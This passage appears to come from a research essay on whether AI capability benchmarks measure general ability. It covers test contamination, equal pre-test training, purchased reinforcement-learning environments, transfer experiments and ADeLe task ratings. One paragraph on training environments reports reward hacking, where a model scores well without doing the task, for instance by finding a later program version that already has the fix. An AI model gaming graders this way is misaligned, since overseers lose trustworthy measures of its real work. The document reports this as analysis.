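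These experiments show why holding out some of a benchmark's items does not make it a held-out task. The two halves of a randomly split benchmark require the same methods, have the same format and often share shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' experiment on healthcare questions had the same result under reinforcement learning. *Position* (2025), which advocates evaluating AI through competitions, describes a stricter design in which no test example may be too similar to any training example. That design would exclude the unseen half of MuSR, because the model has trained on the other half.

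The training in these experiments was far more concentrated than ordinary training, so Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR experiment with a more realistic mixture. They estimated from MBPP that any given test item has about four semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, then repeated the training with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean models on the unseen questions.

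That mixture is realistic for each question, but not for a typical benchmark. It assumes that MuSR questions are as common in training data as basic Python exercises, but the search found none. Olmo's result is also less clear than those for the other two models, both Qwen. After five passes, Olmo's clean and contaminated versions were level on the unseen questions, and part of the later gap came from the clean version's score falling from 57% to 51%.

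Training collections have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that part of the recent progress on reasoning benchmarks reflects the semantic duplicates this growth has added. If so, scores on many unrelated benchmarks would rise together even if no developer was trying to raise them. This would be a contingent world, with more data as the common cause of the separate gains. The hypothesis remains untested, because the team searched only one model's training data and did not compare earlier and later collections.

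### Why newer models looked better

A developer can raise a score without using anything equivalent to a test item. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any training choice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation, such as adding questions and answers to the pre-training data or choosing a data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. The paper treats these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that they can distort comparisons between models.

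They studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. To compare newer and older models with equal compute, they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *q*

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its pre-training compute, and *q* is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise once log *C* exceeds *c*, at a rate set by *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. *θ* was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

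The researchers then gave every model the same training before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. The researchers also trained only some of the older models on these questions, which gave those models an advantage over the other older models similar to the one newer models had shown, and this advantage disappeared when all the older models received the training.

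Changing the answer format helped to explain the MMLU result. In the usual version, the model chooses from four listed options. A "cloze" version gives the model only the question, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage on the cloze version of MMLU. They also had no advantage on the standard cloze versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but when these were rewritten as multiple-choice questions, the newer models had an advantage about as large as on the usual version of MMLU. They therefore seemed to be better at handling multiple-choice questions, rather than to know more or to have memorised the answers.

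The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model the test's format, but it may also teach mathematics. If newer models had gained real mathematical skill from similar training, giving older models that training would also remove the newer models' advantage. The experiment shows that targeted training can account for the difference, but not that the resulting skill was superficial.

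Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers left the practice open to everyone instead of banning it. Athletes came to consider it an excellent way to train. The analogy also illustrates the difficulty with GSM8K, since preparing for one event can improve performance in others.

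### Giving every model the same training

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine. To compare what models can achieve with equal preparation, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, using up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training questions. Without equal preparation, a worse model may win because it has "simply crammed better for the test", as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* explains.

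They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the proportion of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the proportion put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the extra training and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

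| Benchmarks compared | Average τ without equal training | Average τ with equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics with mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language understanding with language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding with question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics with science | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Agreement between subjects became almost as strong as agreement within a subject. Zhang and colleagues also found that the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, while the second's fell from 13% to 7%. For the 26 models in the Qwen family, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%.

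They describe the table of scores as "essentially rank one". In a table of exactly rank one, every entry is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. After subtracting each benchmark's average, such a table would fit a one-factor model with no specific part and no noise. Equal preparation brought the scores close to that pattern because it removed many of the reasons a model might be unusually good at one benchmark but not others.

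The extra training could have produced the agreement, so the researchers looked for signs of it before that training. They measured how well each original model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have trained on. For base models, the ranking on this test agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for models that already had instruction training, which tends to weaken text prediction. The result for base models suggests that the common order existed before the extra training. However, the 2025 text provided held-out items rather than a held-out task, because every base model is trained to predict text.

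### Why the common factor became stronger

Preparation can either strengthen or weaken a general factor, depending on how evenly developers spread it across tasks. Let the score of model *i* on task *j* be

*g*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *g*ᵢ is general ability, *u*ᵢ is preparation that helps equally on every task, *v*ᵢⱼ is extra preparation for task *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. If these are independent and have variances of 1, *U*, *V* and *E*, any two tasks correlate at

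*r* = (1 + *U*) / (1 + *U* + *V* + *E*)

Preparation raises the correlation when it is spread evenly across the two tasks, because it helps on both, and lowers it when it is uneven. If every model receives the same preparation and earlier differences no longer matter, *U* and *V* both become zero and the correlation becomes 1/(1 + *E*).

Suppose *E* is 0.15. Equal training raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.87 both when *U* is zero and *V* is 0.28 and when *U* and *V* are both 0.5. The rise shows that uneven preparation had been lowering the correlation, but it doesn't rule out evenly spread preparation. As in the second case, evenly spread preparation could have accounted for a third of the variance that the tasks shared before the extra training.

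The factor that remains after equal training is better evidence of something general. If models differed only because of how much effort developers had put into each task, giving every model enough of the same training on a task should leave few differences between them. Large differences remained, and they were similar across benchmarks. Developers' effort on each task is therefore a poor explanation for the common order, provided the extra training outweighed earlier differences in preparation. It may not have done so completely, because Zhang and colleagues used a limited form of fine-tuning and acknowledge that some models may not have adapted fully.

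The remaining factor also rises with pre-training compute. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a larger model can learn more from the same examples. The rise might reflect one ability, or larger models might acquire more of the many small abilities in Thomson's theory. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that compute and whether a model was newer or older together explained more than 90% of the variation in MMLU and GSM8K scores, both before and after equal training. After equal training, whether a model was newer or older hardly mattered, so compute accounted for most of the explained variation. Comparing models with similar compute would show whether they still rank in a common order across tasks.

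The choice of benchmarks probably also favoured agreement. Most of the 24 are multiple-choice tests, and none involves writing software or acting as an agent. Zhang and colleagues excluded six others because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve. If models differ in which tasks they can learn, the difference would be easiest to see on the excluded benchmarks.

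Testing models after equal training also measures how well they do a task once trained on it, which can differ from how well they do it now. A model may fail at a task today and do it well after 50,000 examples. The results are therefore more direct evidence of a shared capacity to benefit from training than of a shared ability to do tasks without it. The capacity to learn may matter more to someone choosing a model to adapt, but a user who gives a finished model an unfamiliar task depends on what it can already do.

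All 61 models were open, which let the researchers train them. Some commercial developers do not easily allow outsiders to train their models, so nobody knows whether equal training would remove the strengths that Burnham saw in Claude models. Those developers also train their models on commercially supplied tasks, and an outsider could not easily match that training even with permission to fine-tune.

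### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore developed a method that prepares models by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, mostly without the answers.

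The model first trains on one question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each of the other questions 32 times, and the training procedure treats the most common answer as correct and rewards responses that match it. This can make a model give more consistently the answers it already gives fairly often, but it adds no new information about which answers are right. After this training, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

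Wang and Heckel also compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that other researchers had trained to reason better. In the original reports, these versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After the new preparation, the difference nearly vanished, mainly because the base model improved. Versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead, so not every gain from later training came from familiarity with the task.

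The scores before preparation came from the original reports, while those after it came from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so differences in settings may explain part of the change. After preparation, one trained version of a Llama model fell from 50% to 46% on MATH500, while its base model rose from 0.6% to 41%. Modest changes in settings are unlikely to explain such a large improvement in the base model, but its initial score near zero suggests that it had trouble with the test's format.

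To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost equal, which makes memorisation unlikely. But the MuSR experiment produced equally close scores after a model had gained 21 points from training on the task, so this check cannot show whether the preparation revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The reward is some evidence that the ability already existed, since it uses only the model's own answers after the first question. The reward also limits the method to tasks where the most common answer is a reasonable guide to the correct one. Wang and Heckel say the method is unsuitable for writing code, and they have not yet tried it on tasks that take many steps.

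## Purchased training environments and how far training transfers

Leading developers increasingly train their models by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces, many bought from outside suppliers. A developer that buys environments for fifty kinds of work can raise its model's scores on fifty benchmarks at once. Whether the model also improves at a fifty-first kind depends on how far the training transfers, and researchers have measured transfer mostly in small models.

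### How a model learns from an environment

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. They describe a training environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files or simulated software those actions affect. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Excel, for example, the instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one, such as fixing a bug in a particular version of a program so that it passes a set of tests.

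The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training signal for an attempt is

*A* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

where *R* is the attempt's score and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same task. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets a signal of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. Buyers therefore want tasks of suitable difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves about 70% of attempts.

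The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Reward hacking could also produce misleading correlations in progress across benchmarks, because a model that has learned such a trick could gain on every benchmark with the same weakness.

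### Suppliers and prices

Specialised start-ups build many of the training environments. Companies that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Surge, Mercor and Turing, now sell environments too. AI companies also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. One founder told Barber and Denain that in-house development had become substantially more common.

The first training environments covered mathematics and coding. By the time of the interviews, growth was mainly in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Coding environments were also becoming more realistic, adding the project-tracking tools that programmers use at work. One interviewee thought that demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and a supplier said that mathematics tasks were easy to create but that training on them transferred less well to other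 abilities.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract with an AI company | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Suppliers sell some environments exclusively to one customer and others to several. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. That ratio would make sense if suppliers otherwise expected to sell the same environment to four or five developers, although the interviews do not include the number of buyers.

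In September 2025, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compared this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. These figures date from the start of 2026 at the latest, and Barber and Denain expected the market to change quickly.

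At the usual prices, 1,000 tasks in each of fifty kinds of work would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Fifty complex software copies at $300,000 each would add $15 million. A developer with a budget of $1 billion could therefore afford targeted training on far more kinds of work than most capability indexes cover.

### How purchases can imitate a general factor

In Burnham's contingent world, training on one kind of work never helps with any other, but a developer can still raise its scores on fifty kinds of work by buying environments for all fifty. If the suppliers sell the same environments to its competitors, those scores rise at several companies within a few months, and the developers with the largest budgets lead on all of them.

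In the invented example below, four developers release models in the same month. They buy environments for three kinds of office work from the same suppliers, but nobody sells environments for cryptic crosswords. The last four columns give the percentage of test problems that each model solves.

| Developer | Tasks bought of each kind | Spreadsheets | Customer records | Travel booking | Cryptic crosswords |
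|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 35 | 29 | 43 | 22 |
| Q | 1,000 | 40 | 33 | 46 | 24 |
| R | 2,000 | 50 | 41 | 52 | 21 |
| S | 3,000 | 60 | 49 | 58 | 23 |

The three office scores correlate perfectly because each depends only on the number of tasks bought, so a single factor explains all the variance in them. When crosswords are included, the first principal component still explains 75% of the variance. Comparing models of the same age does not remove the pattern, since these models all came out in the same month. Adjusting for compute might remove it, but could also hide real general capability.

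The imitation is visible in the crossword column, where the developers' ranking is almost unrelated to their ranking in the other columns. Timing could also reveal it. If travel environments went on sale only in July, a developer might gain 18 points on spreadsheets and 1 on travel booking in the first half of the year, then 2 and 16 in the second. A shared ability would be unlikely to raise the two scores one after the other. An exclusive deal would produce a similar pattern, in which one company's models suddenly improved at a kind of work and its competitors' models did not.

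Testers could also change the software but keep the work the same. A model that had practised only in a copy of one customer database might do much worse in an invented one with different menus. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: agents usually train in a few fixed environments, and their performance often collapses when the rules change.

These checks are harder in practice because suppliers don't always know how customers use their products, and outsiders know even less. A new model may also combine several months of purchases, which makes it hard to match a gain to a particular purchase. Even a sudden gain confined to purchased kinds of work would show only that targeted training caused that gain. General capability could still be growing more slowly at the same time, and detecting that would require tasks outside the purchases.

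### What the purchases say about generalisation

Patel treats the purchases as evidence of weak generalisation. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on companies "baking in" skills, he pointed out that people do not rehearse every program they might use at work. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared this kind of training to the era of expert systems, when programmers encoded specialists' reasoning by hand. Specialists now supply examples that the model learns to imitate.

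One reply is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which developers cannot teach the model in advance.

The purchases are good evidence against perfect transfer, but weaker evidence against substantial transfer. Suppose training on other tasks improved a model's spreadsheet work 70% as much as training on spreadsheets would. A developer with many customers who use spreadsheets might still pay for the other 30%. Some buyers also seem to expect transfer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in a collection should draw on common skills, which would make little sense as advice if training on each task improved only that task.

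Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, takes a milder view than Patel. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that developers laboriously build many simulated "gyms", each for a narrow set of tasks. He calls progress piecemeal but expects it to remain rapid, because the piecemeal improvements add to a limited but real ability to generalise. This resembles Burnham's view of how progress could continue in a contingent world.

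Others see the purchases as a way to make models more broadly capable. Amodei expects training on varied reinforcement learning tasks to generalise, as training on varied web text did. A reader commenting on Patel's essay similarly suggested that models trained in enough different environments might learn to work out unfamiliar situations as they go, taking notes along the way. On this view, a new environment is valuable mainly because it differs from the existing ones.

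In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt responds to people who told him that companies were using poor training environments and that progress would jump once they bought good ones. He argues that better environments probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already includes their effect. Continuing the trend would require further improvements of the same kind.

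If Greenblatt is right, a steady rise in a capability index is not evidence that purchases contributed little. His argument leaves open whether they produced broad or narrow skills, since either could keep an index rising. It also implies that a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming developers will keep finding and paying for better training material.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

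Controlled experiments can measure transfer directly because the researchers know what the model trained on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

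| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare examinations (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
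| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising invented information (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. The median gain was about 9 points, a third of the gain in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning raised the mathematics score almost as much but lowered six of the other eight. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested more than 20 reasoning models that other teams had released.

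Some of the gains probably came from learning to give usable answers. The model started with no instruction training, and both methods raised its planning score from 11% to over 65%, even though one of them damaged most other skills. Mathematics problems would be unlikely to teach planning so well to a model that could not already plan. The smallest gains were on instruction following and healthcare questions. Mathematics training raised the model's HeadQA score by less than 3 points, whereas Chen and colleagues had raised a different model's score by 23 points by training it on healthcare questions.

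Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but they improved substantially at each of the other three only after training on examples from that subject.

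The researchers suggest that mathematics, code and science are common in pre-training data, so reinforcement learning on almost anything helps the model use what it already knows, while less familiar subjects require new skills. Difficulty may also explain the pattern, since the tasks with the lowest initial scores gained least from training on other subjects. But it does not easily explain the results on tables. On HiTab, a table test, two 7-billion-parameter models trained by other teams mainly on mathematics scored 50% and 54%, compared with 74% for Cheng and colleagues' model trained on all six subjects.

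Training on a mixture of all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. In this small-scale example of the purchasing confound, someone who knew nothing about the training would see six scores rise together and might infer a large gain in general capability, even though three of the six subjects had needed their own training examples.

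The full versions of these models were also evaluated on two tests outside the six subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version beat the best comparable model by an average of 8 points across all 17 tests, but a competitor beat it on both outside tests. The 32-billion-parameter version led on both, though by only 0.2 points on instruction following. A broad lead was therefore a poor guide to performance on less familiar work.

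Transfer can also be negative. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture of difficulties, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 22%. But its score on HumanEval's fairly easy programming exercises fell from 82% to 73%.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer. It compared 18 open models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, the training raised scores by 2.9 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in others. The median change in the other subjects was a loss of 2.5 points. Results varied widely. One model gained 30 points in the subject it was trained on and lost 23 outside it, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

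Those models differed in many ways besides the subjects they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own subject, although training on mathematics helped with code. The copy trained on knowledge-based subjects got better at mathematics and worse at the tests of its own subject, which suggests that "knowledge-based" was too loose a category to count as one kind of task.

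The result also depended on the starting model. Mathematics training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores in other subjects by 1.8 points but raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's by 1.4, a statistically significant gain. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for limited transfer than for no transfer.

### Training agents in one environment or many

Purchased environments mostly teach models to act over many steps, which may transfer differently from answering questions. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama agent with 8 billion parameters in one simulated environment at a time, such as household chores, online shopping or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

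| Training | Household chores | Shopping | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| Household chores | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Shopping | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 |

The agent improved greatly in whichever environment it trained in, but its other scores mostly fell or stayed about the same. The drops in its shopping scores are partly due to the experiment's design. The original model could hardly shop, so the researchers first gave it some shopping practice, and later training may have erased that recent skill. This does not explain the drop in its household chore scores.

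Surface similarity between environments did not predict transfer well. In a further experiment with a different starting model, household training lowered the score in a simulated science laboratory from 18% to 10%, although both environments involve finding and handling objects. Training on Sokoban lowered it less, to 13%. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their other skills when the training environment gives them more information to sift and requires longer plans. They compared only four environments, but they also tested the effect of extra information by adding irrelevant details to the training tasks. This raised the shopping score after household training from 15% to 24%, still well below the original 34%.

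Training in a single environment can improve a model's performance on similar work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained a model in a simulated customer-support company with 23 software tools. The model's success rate on held-out tasks in that company rose from 25% to 37%. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks, roughly 40% to 65% of its gain in the simulated company. All three benchmarks resembled the training tasks. The largest gain was on a test of retail customer service, and the other two tests also involved using software tools. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training environments and benefits from evidence that they teach broad skills.

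Variety in training environments seems to increase transfer. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that generate puzzles, check the answers by program, and make the puzzles harder as the model improves. They trained four models, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the environments, then tested them on 50 others. Every model did better on the unseen environments when it had trained on a larger number of environments. The benefit came from variety rather than more data, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems and the training setup was otherwise the same.

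The 50 environments were strictly held out, because the models had trained on no puzzles of those kinds. But the same team had built all 400 environments, and all of them used text problems with checkable answers. A more demanding test used six outside benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Training on all 400 environments raised one model's average by 3.4 points. Continuing its original training instead raised the average by only 0.5 points, even with more than three times the compute. That model had already practised all three subjects extensively, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to unfamiliar kinds of work.

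*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety. A Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four coding environments improved more in mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems.

### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The experiment closest to the scale of a leading model is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes a model that performs similarly to GPT-5 on reasoning tests. A program based on an AI model built 1,827 of the model's training environments, including their tools, tasks and graders. One task was to plan a three-day trip within a set of interlocking budget rules.

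To isolate the effect of these environments, the company took a version of the model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it on them alone. It improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were not in that training, so varied practice with tools helped it use unfamiliar ones. A separate model with reinforcement learning only in coding and web search, two other valuable kinds of work, did not improve on these benchmarks. This comparison is less well controlled than the small-model experiments because the second model may have differed in other ways.

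Developers' descriptions of transfer should also be read carefully. DeepSeek says that another version of the model reached gold-medal level in two international programming competitions "without targeted training", but it uses a competitive-programming problem as an example of the reasoning data it trains its models on. Practice on such problems would count as targeted training in the sense used here, even if DeepSeek never prepared for those particular competitions.

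Training may transfer either more or less in the largest models. If mathematics, code and science benefit from other training because pre-training made them familiar, more subjects should benefit in a model with broader pre-training. Leading developers also train on many kinds of work together, which should prevent much of the forgetting that Liu and colleagues saw after training in one environment. But Hu and colleagues found that gains in the trained subject grew faster with model size than gains outside it. The gap also widened during training before it levelled off, and leading developers train for much longer.

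Building environments automatically may make the confound harder to detect. Zeng and colleagues tried to build environments with leading models, but struggled to maintain quality and built all 400 by hand. DeepSeek reported its automatically built collection a month later. If developers can produce environments this way, they can cover many kinds of work without buying environments, and outsiders will learn less from market prices and supplier contracts about what the models were trained on.

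A developer could measure transfer at full scale by training two copies of a model on the same environments, but leaving out the spreadsheet environments for one copy. If the spreadsheet score rose by 20 points in the complete copy and 6 in the other, about 30% of the gain would have come from transfer. Repeating this for several kinds of work would show how much of the co-movement came from training each one separately. This would be expensive because each omission requires another training run, but a developer could begin with shorter runs on a smaller version of its model.

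## What makes a task unrelated and undisclosed

Outsiders cannot exclude a purchase from a developer's training, so they have to look for tasks the developer is unlikely to have trained for, either directly or through something similar. This requires a definition of "similar" and a way to keep the task secret from the developer.

### Four definitions of "unrelated"

Some pairs of tasks are unrelated under one definition but related under another. Chess puzzles and theorem proving have different subject matter, but both require searching through long chains of exact steps. Filing an expense claim and updating a customer record may involve different software, but an office worker would use much the same skills for both.

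The easiest way to define unrelated tasks is by subject matter. This separates chess from theorem proving, but practice at one could still help with the other. A test's label may also be inaccurate. One set of civil service examination questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it also relies heavily on most other abilities.

If we define relatedness by the abilities tasks require, chess and theorem proving would be partly related and the two office tasks would be nearly the same. This definition is closer to what matters for transfer, since training that improves an ability should help on any task that needs it. To use this definition, the tester needs a list of abilities and a way to rate tasks on them before seeing any scores.

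A task's distance from the training data measures how much it differs from what the model has seen, so it doesn't show whether two tasks resemble each other. Chess and theorem proving both appear often on the web, so both are probably close to the training data even if they have little in common. This definition is the most directly relevant to whether a model was trained for a task, but applying it requires training data that developers keep secret.

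A statistical definition would call two tasks unrelated if their scores no longer correlate once the analyst has removed the general factor. For standardised scores, the correlation between tasks *j* and *h* is

*r*ⱼₕ = *l*ⱼ*l*ₕ + *c*ⱼₕ

where *l*ⱼ and *l*ₕ are the tasks' loadings on the general factor and *c*ⱼₕ is whatever else they share. Under this definition, tasks are unrelated if *c*ⱼₕ is close to zero. But if a tester picks only such tasks, every correlation will be close to *l*ⱼ*l*ₕ, which is the pattern that a single factor predicts. The tester has selected tasks that fit one factor, so the good fit is no evidence of general capability.

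In the earlier example of four developers buying office environments, spending produced the correlation between spreadsheets and travel booking. A single factor accounts for all of that correlation, so the tasks would count as unrelated under the definition, and their correlation would be mistaken for evidence of a shared ability.

Choosing tasks with one set of models and looking for the factor in another would reduce the influence of chance, but it would not remove the effect of spending. The result also depends on the models in the sample. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis cannot find a capability that nearly every model of a generation has, because that capability explains no differences between the models. Two tasks that rely on it could therefore look unrelated.

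### Rating tasks with ADeLe

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) makes the definition based on abilities usable. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales for rating a question's demands, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks and tests, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a naive guess would be wrong.

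Each scale has a written description of every level, with three example questions. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand, and define its ability as the level at which it would solve half the questions. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences. Adding other models to the study would not change that figure, but could change a factor score or a position on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

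Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, which uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained predictors on the text of the questions, one by fine-tuning a language model and one from word embeddings, which are numerical summaries of words.

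| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings lose less accuracy than the other methods when the questions are less familiar. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o, "even on tasks that are unfamiliar". This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.85, and AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

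These tasks were new to the predictor, but the models may have trained on all of them, so the results are not evidence that the models' skills transfer. The predictions also do not establish that there are 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted almost as well as the full set.

For choosing dissimilar tasks, the ratings are more useful than the predictions. The invented ratings below cover five of the scales.

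| Task | Logical reasoning | Spatial reasoning | Formal sciences | Attention | Other minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Theorem proving | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Expense claims | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Customer records | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Settling a family quarrel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If *a*ₛ and *b*ₛ are two tasks' ratings on scale *s*, one measure of their similarity is

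Σₛ *a*ₛ*b*ₛ / √(Σₛ *a*ₛ² × Σₛ *b*ₛ²)

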